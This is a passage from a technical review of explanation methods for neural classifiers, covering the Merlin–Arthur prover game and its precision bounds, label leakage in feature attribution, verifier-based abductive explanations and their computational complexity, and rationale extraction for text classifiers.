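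In their illustration, the classes are boats and islands, and both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky. Merlin can set up a code by sending sea for boats and sky for islands. But Morgana can then send the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then get a correct answer only by sending part of a boat or an island.

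Arthur's loss adds up two cross-entropies. Write $A_t$ for the probability he gives the correct class and $A_0$ for "don't know":

$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\log A_t(\text{Merlin's features}) \;-\; \gamma\,\log\big(A_0 + A_t\big)(\text{Morgana's features}).$$

Merlin lowers the first cross-entropy and Morgana raises the second. The weight $\gamma$ is above 0.5, which puts more emphasis on resisting Morgana.

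*Completeness*, written $1-\epsilon_c$, is the share of test inputs for which Arthur gives the correct class from Merlin's features. *Soundness*, written $1-\epsilon_s$, is the share for which Morgana fails to make him give the wrong class. Each is computed separately for the two classes, and the lower value is used.

We want to know the *precision* of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another random input containing the same features has the same class. This is probabilistic sufficiency for the true class, with real data as the fill. Measuring it directly would require a model of the data, which the game is designed to avoid.

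The first theorem, the min-max theorem, applies when every input belongs to exactly one of two classes. For a given Merlin, let $\epsilon_M$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails when he plays his best strategy and Morgana plays her best reply. Arthur fails on an input if he doesn't get the class right from Merlin's features or if Morgana tricks him into choosing the wrong class. Then Merlin's features completely determine the class within some set of inputs that covers at least $1 - \epsilon_M$ of the data.

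To prove this, we first remove every input on which Arthur fails. Suppose two of the remaining inputs belong to different classes, and Merlin's features for the first also occur in the second. Morgana could then send those features from the second input, and Arthur would give the wrong class. This is a contradiction, because the second input would already have been removed.

### Fish and fruit

The theorem covers only the inputs that remain, and the few it leaves out can matter a great deal. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second class has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish to indicate the first class and a piece of fruit to indicate the second. This fails only on the two pictures with six items, so $\epsilon_M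 = 2/14$, or about 14%.

But each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class and its precision is 0.5. Morgana can exploit the fish only in the one picture where they all occur together, so she rarely succeeds.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this *asymmetric feature correlation*. For a feature $v$ in a set $F$ and a class $l$, they compare two probabilities, both restricted to inputs that contain at least one feature from $F$:

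$$\kappa_l(v, F) = \frac{P(\text{an input of the other class contains } v)}{P(\text{an input of class } l \text{ contains } v)}.$$

For a given fish, the numerator is 1, because the only picture with fish in the second class contains all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. The constant $\kappa$ for a dataset takes the feature with the highest ratio in each input, averages these ratios, and then takes the largest average over all sets $F$ and both classes.

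The second theorem gives a lower bound on the precision for the whole dataset, without assuming that anyone plays perfectly:

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)} .$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The *relative success rate* $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs where both could use the same features, and it is 1 if Morgana finds them as well as Merlin does. In the fish example, the bound is 0.36 and the true precision is 0.5.

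How useful the bound is depends mostly on $\kappa$. If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally common and $\alpha = 1$, the precision is at least 0.90 when $\kappa = 1$, but this guarantee falls to 0.61 when $\kappa = 10$, not much better than a coin flip. Nobody knows how to compute $\kappa$ for a real dataset. It cannot exceed the number of features an input contains, but that is roughly the number of pixels if a feature is a rectangle of fixed size, and about $2^n$ if any set of $n$ pixels counts. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is small, and suggest that even where it is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit it.

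### MNIST and a hiring test

They tested the assumption on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small sets of pixels recur often enough in MNIST that they could estimate the precision by counting. One set that Merlin chose for a 4 occurs in 13 images, all of them 4s, and another chosen for a 2 occurs in 16 images, all of them 2s. The selectors were either U-Nets or optimisers that search for the best mask for each image. In every setup the theoretical bound stayed below the measured precision, as it should if the assumption holds.

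The bound was close to the measured value for large masks but fell sharply for very small ones, so it is weakest for minimal explanations. The drop was partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a U-Net and Morgana an optimiser, because Morgana could search each test image directly while Merlin relied on what he had learned in training.

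A second experiment shows what the adversary, Morgana, adds. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records and trained Arthur to accept only men. Merlin could send him one feature and was penalised for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur discriminated successfully while the explanations looked harmless. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. With a much higher penalty he hid it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

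This result required removing "marital status" and "relationship" from the records. Both correlate strongly with sex, so Merlin could use them as real evidence, and no adversary could prevent that. High precision shows that a feature is informative, but it doesn't show that the feature caused a decision.

Merlin's loss also contains the correct class. A Merlin that optimises a mask for each image therefore needs the label at test time, which a new image doesn't have. To check soundness, an auditor needs a Morgana at least as capable as the Merlin under audit.

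### Frozen classifiers and true labels

A frozen classifier cannot learn a code in which the mask's pattern stands for the class. If a mask keeps only one grey corner pixel, the classifier's earlier training determines its answer, and the selector cannot give that pixel a new meaning. Methods that adjust only the mask, from Fong and Vedaldi's to Suhail and colleagues', therefore avoid this problem, but sufficient subset training does not, because the classifier trains on its own masks. The problem can also return if someone evaluates a frozen classifier's masks by training a new network on them.

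However, a frozen classifier can recognize some classes from shape alone. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with an all-black image. If a mask keeps a cat-shaped region and random noise fills the rest, a classifier can detect a cat, although the kept pixels are all black. One check is to apply the same mask to an unrelated photograph. If the classifier still gives the same label, the label comes from the mask's outline.

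Explanations can also omit a switch without any training. Suppose a frozen classifier outputs $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and zeros replace removed features. On the input $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$, the set {$b$} is sufficient because replacing $c$ with zero leaves it unchanged. When $c = 1$, removing it flips the switch, so the explanation may need to keep it. The explanations therefore omit $c$ only when $c = 0$, as with the café's warm days. Testing {$b$} with random values for $a$ and $c$ would reveal the omission.

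The remaining leak occurs when the person running the method supplies the true label. Most explanation methods require a class to explain, and some evaluations use the true one. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation can then predict the label better than the full input does. Suppose a classifier assigns class A a probability of 0.8 from the word $u$ alone, 0.2 from $v$ alone, and 0.5 from both. On texts that contain both words, the classifier can only guess. But if we explain the true label, we keep $u$ for every A and $v$ for every B, and the classifier predicts the right class from the kept word every time.

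They found signs of this on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When given the true label, many of seven common methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, picked features that predicted the label better than the full input did. Errors in the network that scored the features could explain some of this difference. But features picked by methods that weren't given the label outperformed the full input by much less, so leakage is more likely to be the main cause.

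*Don't be fooled* also proves that an explanation computed from the input alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full input does. Explaining the classifier's predicted class is therefore safe in this respect. Stalder and colleagues' Explainer is also safe because it receives only the image at test time, even though it was trained on correct labels.

Explaining the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is in individual cases. A patient's discharge note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but an explanation that drops "denies" from "denies chest pain" might make the chance look like 80%. ResNet-18's extra confidence in the explanation of the herding dog is the same kind of change. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend scoring features by the KL divergence over all classes, which counts evidence both for and against the predicted class.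 When every method explained the predicted class or used no class, the KL-based methods did better on average on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but not on the discharge notes.

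## Explanations with a proof

Only a proof can rule out that a stronger attack would change the label. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof. Given a network and a region of inputs, it proves that every input in the region gets the same label or returns a *counterexample*, an input that gets a different one, though fast verifiers sometimes do neither. Suppose we fix some features at their original values and let the others take any value in the region. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same, the fixed features are robustly sufficient. If it is also true that releasing any one of them would let the label change, they form an *abductive explanation*.

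Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed such explanations for neural networks by translating the network into constraints. For each ReLU unit, a yes/no variable records whether the unit is on or off. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, so a standard solver can search the combinations of values for one that allows another label. A network with 20 hidden units has up to $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and each additional unit doubles that. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the size of the network still largely determines how long a proof takes.

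A proof depends on the region of inputs it covers as much as on the classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues require the proof to hold for all possible inputs, while most later work on images requires it only within a small ball around the input. *Slice and Explain* (2026), another logic-based method, defines abductive explanations with a separate interval for each feature.

### Freeing one feature at a time

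The usual way to find an abductive explanation is the *deletion algorithm*:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the label can now change.
3. If it can, fix the feature again for good. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs to the region, so a counterexample that forced us to keep a feature is still in the region at the end. This argument fails with a single fixed fill, because adding original pixels to a sufficient set can change the label, as it did with the ladybug.

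The result depends on the order of the features. The earlier classifier gives a positive label when $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2$ is above zero. If the input is $(1,1,1)$ and each free feature can take any value from 0 to 1, $z$ is lowest when every free feature is 0.

| Step | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free 1: lowest $z$ is 1, leave it free | Free 3: lowest $z$ is 3, leave it free |
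| 2 | Free 2: lowest $z$ is −1, fix it again | Free 2: lowest $z$ is 1, leave it free |
| 3 | Free 3: lowest $z$ is 0, fix it again | Free 1: lowest $z$ is −2, fix it again |
| Explanation | {2, 3} | {1} |

Both explanations are correct and subset-minimal, but one is twice as large as the other.

Ignatiev and colleagues show the same effect on MNIST. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave quite different explanations. They suggest trying several orders to find explanations that are easier to interpret. This is reasonable for presentation, but the user then partly chooses how the explanation looks, as with hand-set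 loss weights.

On average, these explanations kept 63.92% of the 784 pixels, or about 500, and took 53 seconds each.

### How hard the smallest set is

The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, but finding a cardinality-minimal explanation is much harder. The decision problem is whether a sufficient set of at most $k$ features exists. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove the following for ReLU networks with $n$ input features and any $\gamma > 0$, where $\ell(u)$ is the label of an input $u$.

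| Sufficiency | Question | Exact answer | Approximation that is still hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed fill $z$ | $\exists S,\ \lvert S\rvert \le k:\ \ell(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \ell(x)$ | NP-complete | Within a factor $n^{1-\gamma}$ (NP-hard) |
| Robust | $\exists S,\ \lvert S\rvert \le k\ \ \forall z \in B_\epsilon(x):\ \ell(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \ell(x)$ | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Within a factor $n^{1/2-\gamma}$ ($\Sigma_2^P$-hard) |
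| Probabilistic | $\exists S,\ \lvert S\rvert \le k:\ \Pr_z[\ell(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \ell(x)] \ge 1-\delta$ | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard | Within a factor $n^{1-\gamma}$ (NP-hard) |

With a fixed fill, one run of the network checks a proposed set, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible sets. With robust sufficiency, even checking one set is hard, because it means ruling out every fill that changes the label. The full problem is to decide whether there exists a set that keeps the label for all fills, and this "exists, for all" pattern defines $\Sigma_2^P$. With random fills, checking a set means working out what share of the fills keeps the label. $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ contains the problems that could be solved by guessing an answer and checking it with a machine that instantly settles questions about such shares.

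The last column concerns explanations that are close to the smallest. If the smallest set isn't empty, the whole input is at most $n$ times as large, so a guarantee of $n^{1-\gamma}$ would hardly improve on returning the whole input. For robust sufficiency, the factor $\sqrt n$ is 28 on MNIST. All these results describe the worst case over all networks and inputs, so, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out, they don't directly determine how long a heuristic takes in practice.

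An exact search is possible on small inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples to narrow the search, since any valid explanation must include at least one of the features that changed in each counterexample. In the three-feature example, we start with the empty set and get the counterexample $(0,0,0)$, so the explanation must contain feature 1, 2 or 3. If we then try {2}, the counterexample $(0,1,0)$ shows that the explanation must also contain 1 or 3. The smallest sets that satisfy both conditions are {1} and {3}. The verifier proves that {1} is sufficient, and the only smaller set, the empty set, has already failed.

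On congressional voting records with 16 votes each, this search found explanations of 3.46 votes on average, compared with 4.56 for the deletion algorithm. On MNIST, the search found none within an hour.

### Merging neurons and freeing pixels in batches

Two obvious ways to save time are to make each query faster and to ask fewer of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) makes queries faster by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the proof also holds for the original network.

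In a toy network with three hidden neurons, feature 3 alone is sufficient for class 2. After merging all three neurons, the score of class 1 lies between 4 and 28 and that of class 2 between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that feature 3 is sufficient. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves it because they no longer overlap.

When a proof fails, the method runs the smaller network's counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the method splits some merged neurons and tries the proof again.

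This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, and from about 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the time fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8. Without a time limit, the method returns the same explanations as the ordinary deletion algorithm. Its explanations are smaller only when both have to stop early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, for example, its explanation was down to 204 pixels, while the ordinary algorithm's was down to 409.

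Asking fewer queries is riskier. In the three-feature example, freeing only feature 1 leaves $z$ at 1 or more, and freeing only feature 2 leaves it at 2 or more, so each seems unnecessary. If we free both, $z$ can fall to −1. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this mistake by putting a price on each feature. For every competing class $i$, they compute a linear function that is never below the difference between that class's score and the predicted class's score. Let $\bar b^i$ be the value of this function at the original input, and $c_{i,j}$ the most that feature $j$ can add to it. The whole batch $A$ can go free if

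$$\max_i \Big( \bar b^i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j} \Big) \le 0 .$$

In the three-feature example, $z$ is 4 on the full input, and freeing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The total reduction must stay strictly below 4 here, because a $z$ of exactly zero loses the label. If we start with the smallest reductions, freeing features 3 and 2 lowers $z$ by up to 3 in total, and freeing feature 1 as well would exceed the limit. This gives {1}, the smallest explanation, without our having to choose an order. A real network isn't linear, so the estimated reductions are too large at first. FAME therefore limits how many pixels may change at once, frees a batch, and recomputes the estimates.

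The table compares FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier and frees pixels in a fixed order. Pixels can change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on the traffic signs.

| Network | VERIX+: features kept | Time | FAME: features kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
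| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME is faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and keeps fewer features on three. Its explanations aren't always subset-minimal, because it can keep an unnecessary feature when loose bounds overestimate that feature's effect on the decision. VERIX+'s explanations are subset-minimal but still often larger, which shows how much a poor order for testing features can enlarge an explanation. The networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, and the convolutional ones have two layers of four channels followed by a layer of 20 neurons.

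Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks and at most 16 channels per convolutional layer, trained to resist attacks. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 2/255. They report that it freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels before the last stage and 241 after it. These figures are inconsistent, because the last stage can only free more pixels. Either figure would leave more than half of the image in the explanation.

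### Networks designed for proofs

The prices are simplest when the network really is a sum. A *neural additive model* has the form

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ is a small neural network that receives a single feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to bound how far each $f_i$ can move the total towards the other label. They narrow these bounds until they can rank the features, and a binary search then finds how many of the cheapest can go free. The result is a cardinality-minimal explanation, and the number of queries to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

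They compared this with the deletion algorithm, ordering the features either as listed or by the model's sensitivity to each one. The table gives the average number of features kept and the time per input.

| | Smallest set | Deletion, list order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 (36 s) | 16.58 (635 s) | 16.27 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.76 (133 s) | 12.42 (474 s) | 3.82 (408 s) |
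| FICO HELOC | 5.59 (318 s) | 15.60 (146 s) | 9.45 (250 s) |

On CREDIT, ordering by sensitivity gives almost the smallest possible explanations. On Breast Cancer it barely helps, and both orders keep about four times as many features as necessary. The new method is slower than deletion on the HELOC loan data, but its explanations are much smaller.

They also replaced each query with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took 5 to 7 seconds per input, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Testing many values is therefore a poor substitute for a proof, even when each part of the network receives only one number.

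A model that processes each feature separately cannot learn that two features matter in combination. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) adds networks that receive small groups of features. It proves that finding the smallest explanation then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if group size has a fixed limit.

One way around this is to use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which each small network can receive a different value for a shared feature. Suppose feature 2 is free and belongs to two of the networks. When it is 0, they output −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the label doesn't change. But if the first network receives 0 and the second receives 1, the total is −4, and the set fails the stricter test. Sets that pass are always sufficient, though they may be larger than necessary. This method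 gave the smallest average explanations on four of nine tabular datasets.

The other way is to limit which features interact, so that they fall into small separate groups. The explanations are then cardinality-minimal in the ordinary sense. On German Credit, they contained 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds to compute. One version of the deletion algorithm kept 66% and took 51 minutes, and the other kept 55% and took 27 minutes. Larger groups make the model more accurate but the proofs harder. On bike rental data, the method solved every case with groups of up to five interacting features but had difficulty with groups of six.

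These results are encouraging for tables with a few dozen features, but less so for image classifiers in ordinary use. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Why trained masks are so much smaller

Suhail and colleagues call their 1–2% MNIST masks "sharper, more faithful" than the much larger abductive explanations, but only the abductive explanations have to preserve the classifier's decision under every change to the removed pixels.

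A footnote by Ignatiev and colleagues explains part of the difference in size. To guarantee the label, their explanations of a 1 have to fix some pixels away from the stroke at black, because white pixels there could turn the 1 into a 3. A mask with a zero fill doesn't need to keep these pixels, since removing a black pixel leaves it black. The classifier still receives the information that there is no stroke there, but from the fill.

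An example with three features reproduces this. Let the label be "1" when $x_1 - x_2 - x_3 > 0.5$, where $x_1$ is a pixel on the stroke and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are pixels where a 3 would have ink. The input is $(1,0,0)$. If the free features are filled with zeros, {1} is sufficient. If they can take any value from 0 to 1, the only sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}, because ink at either $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes the label.

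Suhail and colleagues also use Gaussian noise as a fill, but it rarely forms the missing strokes of a 3. A verifier checks every possible picture, including those with these strokes.

The gap can be just as large when no realistic alternative exists. In the earlier example with 10,000 removed pixels, random changes of up to 0.1 practically never altered the label, so a mask could leave out all of them. But each pixel can lower the margin of 1 by 0.001, and a verifier has to allow for all of them doing so at once. A proven explanation can therefore leave out at most 999 of these pixels. It must include the other 9,001 to rule out one particular pattern of faint noise, which may never occur in a photograph.

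A large abductive explanation is faithful to the network's behaviour over the whole region, including on inputs that no camera would produce, but it isn't necessarily a better account of what the classifier recognised. The trained mask shows which pixels are enough for the classification when the rest of the image is black or typical noise. In a safety case, where someone might tamper with the input, the proof is the relevant evidence. But 500 pixels that include much of the background are little help in finding out whether a classifier responds to a leash or a printed pattern.

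The comparison would mean more if both methods had the same task. The verifier could test the trained masks over the abductive region, and the deletion algorithm could run with a zero fill. Suhail and colleagues show only pictures, and they don't report the region or the pixel order used for the abductive explanations, both of which could greatly change the explanations' size.

### A trained mask as the first guess

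A mask without a proof can still help find an explanation that has one. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes how to check explanations from any source. A single query determines whether the explanation is sufficient. If it is, the deletion algorithm can start from that explanation instead of the whole input and remove unnecessary features. If it isn't, the algorithm starts from the whole input but tries to free the features outside the explanation first, to keep as much of the explanation as possible.

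The tests used boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. One such model labelled a pit viper "reptile", and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also matches that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation keeps the absence of milk and fins and adds a backbone, a tail, no feathers and no legs.

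On four of five datasets, between 80% and 99.7% of the explanations from Anchors weren't sufficient over all possible inputs, while on the fifth 3% weren't. Checking took between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds on average, and repairs took up to 8 seconds. On German credit records, the proved explanations averaged 9.0 features, compared with 2.2 for Anchors.

Heuristic explanations of neural networks are usually insufficient even when only small changes to the input are allowed. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which limits changes to a ball around the image, explanations from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Explanations from SIS were sufficient for 22% and 0%, respectively.

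A trained mask would probably fail just as often, since its loss doesn't include the worst case. With 98% of the pixels free, the region is so large that a counterexample is easy to find and a proof is difficult, so it would make sense to attack the mask first and use the verifier only if the attack fails. If a mask of 16 MNIST pixels did pass, making it subset-minimal would take at most 16 further queries instead of 784. But the verifier should also test the empty set, since any mask will pass if the empty set does.

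A mask that fails can still provide the order in which the deletion algorithm frees features. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the usual difficulty as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A trained mask estimates this with little computation. In the three-feature example, if the guess is {1}, the algorithm frees features 2 and 3 first and returns {1}. If the guess is a bad one, such as {3}, it returns {2, 3}, which is larger but still correct. The guess affects the size of the explanation and the time it takes to find, but not whether the proof is valid.

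Only the attack is currently practical for the ResNet-18 that labelled the herding dog. A successful attack would produce a picture that keeps the 5% of pixels inside the mask but gets a different label. Comparing it with the original would show which changes outside the mask were enough to alter the decision.

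## Text classifiers and language models

In text, the features are words, and an explanation is a subset of them that researchers call a *rationale*. Removing a word means deleting it or replacing it with something such as a padding token or a vector of zeros. Hase and colleagues found that this choice can change BERT's accuracy by about ten points. Total variation is simpler for text because words run in only one direction. The sum of $|m_t - m_{t-1}|$ over the words counts the places where the selection starts or stops. The penalty is 2 for six consecutive words in the middle of a review and 12 for six isolated words, so it favours phrases.

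### Selecting words from beer reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. The first, the generator, gives each word a probability of selection. The second, the encoder, receives only the selected words and predicts the reviewer's ratings $y$ for appearance, smell and palate. Both networks lower the same loss:

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(m \odot x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}| .$$

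Selecting whole words blocks the gradient, as a hard threshold does in images. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few random selections for each review, compute the loss of each, and adjust the generator to make low-loss selections more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy.

In a test set of 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences concern which aspect. For appearance, the best generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% of the words that an attention-based model weighted most heavily. For palate, this percentage, called precision, was only 80.2% for the generator. A later reimplementation in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) reached similar precision. But precision doesn't measure what a rationale omits, so a single word from the right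 sentence would score 100%.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a second predictor that reads only the words outside the rationale. The generator has to select words so that this predictor fails, which makes the rationale *comprehensive*, meaning that nothing useful is left outside it. In one beer review, Lei and colleagues' method selects "dark-brown/black color", which alone hardly reveals whether the reviewer liked the beer. The new method selects "huge tan" and "thick lacing" (lacing is the foam that sticks to the glass). On reviews cut down to their comments on appearance, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.4%.

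A comprehensive rationale is usually not a minimal sufficient one. For the classifier $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ with both features equal to 1, either feature is sufficient, but a comprehensive rationale must contain both, because a feature left out would still determine the output. Comprehensiveness is the text version of necessity, and it favors larger rationales, which works against the length penalty.

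### MaRC: a mask for a trained classifier

Those methods train a new predictor. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead optimise a mask for a BERT classifier that is already trained. Their method, MaRC, uses the vector of a padding token $b$ as the fill for the masked text $e$. It also scores the complement, which reverses the mask:

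$$\bar e = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot b .$$

With the log probability as the score of class $c$, the loss is

$$-\log f_c(e) + \log f_c(\bar e) + \alpha_1 \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 - \alpha_2 \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i .$$

The first two terms measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the same pair that Dabkowski and Gal used for images. The third is the area penalty squared, so the first few words add almost nothing to it and each further word adds more than the last.

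The last term keeps the rationale compact. Each word has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and its weight also affects the mask values of its neighbours:

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i \, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big).$$

Brinner and Zarrieß want a rationale to show "good" together with a preceding "not". If "good" has a weight of 4 and the rest of the text contributes −2 at every position, the mask value of "good" is 0.88. The word before it gets 0.37 with a width of 1 and 0.75 with a width of 4. The loss rewards large widths but doesn't require them, so the mask can still end abruptly where the classifier's output warrants it.

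The MaRC experiments used film reviews in which people had marked the evidence for a positive or negative label. The table's first two columns measure agreement with these marks. The last two give the average drop in class probability when the classifier is given only the highest-ranked words, and when it is given only the remaining words.

| | Word overlap (F1) | Span overlap (F1) | Fall on rationale alone (lower is better) | Fall without rationale (higher is better) |
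|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the complement term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| MaRC without the width term | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Removing the complement term worsens all four scores. The width term nearly doubles the overlap with marked spans but slightly lowers the last score. Contiguity mostly helps the reader. Shapley value sampling, which adds the words in random order and records how much each one changes the output, matches human judgments less closely but scores much better on the last two measures. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that this procedure is very similar to the test itself.

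The test also replaces words with padding, as MaRC did in its optimisation. Brinner and Zarrieß consider padding uninformative because the classifier was trained on texts that contained it. But padding normally follows the end of a text, and most software excludes it from the model's computations, so padding in the middle of a sentence is probably as unfamiliar an input as a black patch in a photograph. MaRC also takes two to three minutes per text.

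*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) applies these losses during training. One network outputs the class probabilities and a separate mask for every class in a single pass. Its classification loss uses only the full text. To compute the mask losses, the network also processes the two masked texts, but the gradient updates it only through the pass that produced the masks. The network is never trained to classify its own rationales, so it has no direct way to learn to signal the class through its choice of words. Sufficient subset training does train the network to classify its own explanations, which may be one reason its explanations of SNLI pairs kept the label so reliably.

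Brinner and Zarrieß say that the rationales explain the prediction "instead of dictating it", and that classification should not suffer. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is less certain because the mask losses still change the layers that both outputs share. The new complement loss is $\max(0, f_c(\bar e) - \alpha)$, which is zero once the probability falls to $\alpha$. MaRC used a logarithm with no such threshold, so lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improved the objective as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01.

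### The dispute over mutual information

Most rationale training follows the *maximum mutual information* criterion. The mutual information between the label $Y$ and the rationale $Z$ is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

the amount by which reading the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. $H(Y)$ is fixed, so maximising this quantity means minimising the remaining uncertainty, which is what a predictor's cross-entropy estimates.

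Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object that the criterion also rewards spurious words. A beer from a good brewery tends to look good and smell good, so comments on aroma help to predict the rating for appearance. Liu and colleagues propose to judge a rationale by what its removal does to the rest of the review $X_{-Z}$. They maximise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big).$$

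To see the difference, suppose good and bad ratings are equally common, the comment on appearance always reveals the rating, and the comment on aroma matches the rating 80% of the time. The table gives the average value of each criterion in nats.

| Selected words | Mutual information with the label | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 0 | 0 |
| Aroma | 0.19 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.69 | 0.50 |
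| Appearance and aroma | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A generator that starts from neutral words improves under the old criterion by selecting aroma words instead, but it gains nothing under the new one, as Liu and colleagues intend. But their argument only compares selecting one kind of word at a time. Once appearance words are selected, adding aroma words raises the new criterion from 0.50 to 0.69, so only the length limit stops the generator from adding them. Redundancy is also a problem because, if the reviewer praises the appearance twice, removing either comment alone has no effect and the criterion treats each one as noise.

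The new criterion still relies on mutual information. If the predictor's probabilities are correct, the criterion's average over all reviews is $I(Y;X) - I(Y;X_{-Z})$, so maximising it means minimising the information about the label in the words left out. The criterion therefore rewards comprehensiveness but not sufficiency. The predictor trains on full reviews and on remainders, never on the rationale alone.

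The method finds the words that humans annotated more accurately than earlier methods do. When it selected about 10% of the words, its F1 score was 63.5% for palate, compared with 53.1% for the best earlier method. The gain for appearance was smaller, from 63.9% to 65.7%.

Five months later, much the same group raised a different objection in *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They consider a review that says the food is delicious and the writer likes it very much. Either phrase reveals the label, so after finding one, the generator gains almost nothing from the other. To measure this, they took the words annotators had marked in beer reviews and replaced some with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place, adding the rest lowered the cross-entropy only slowly.

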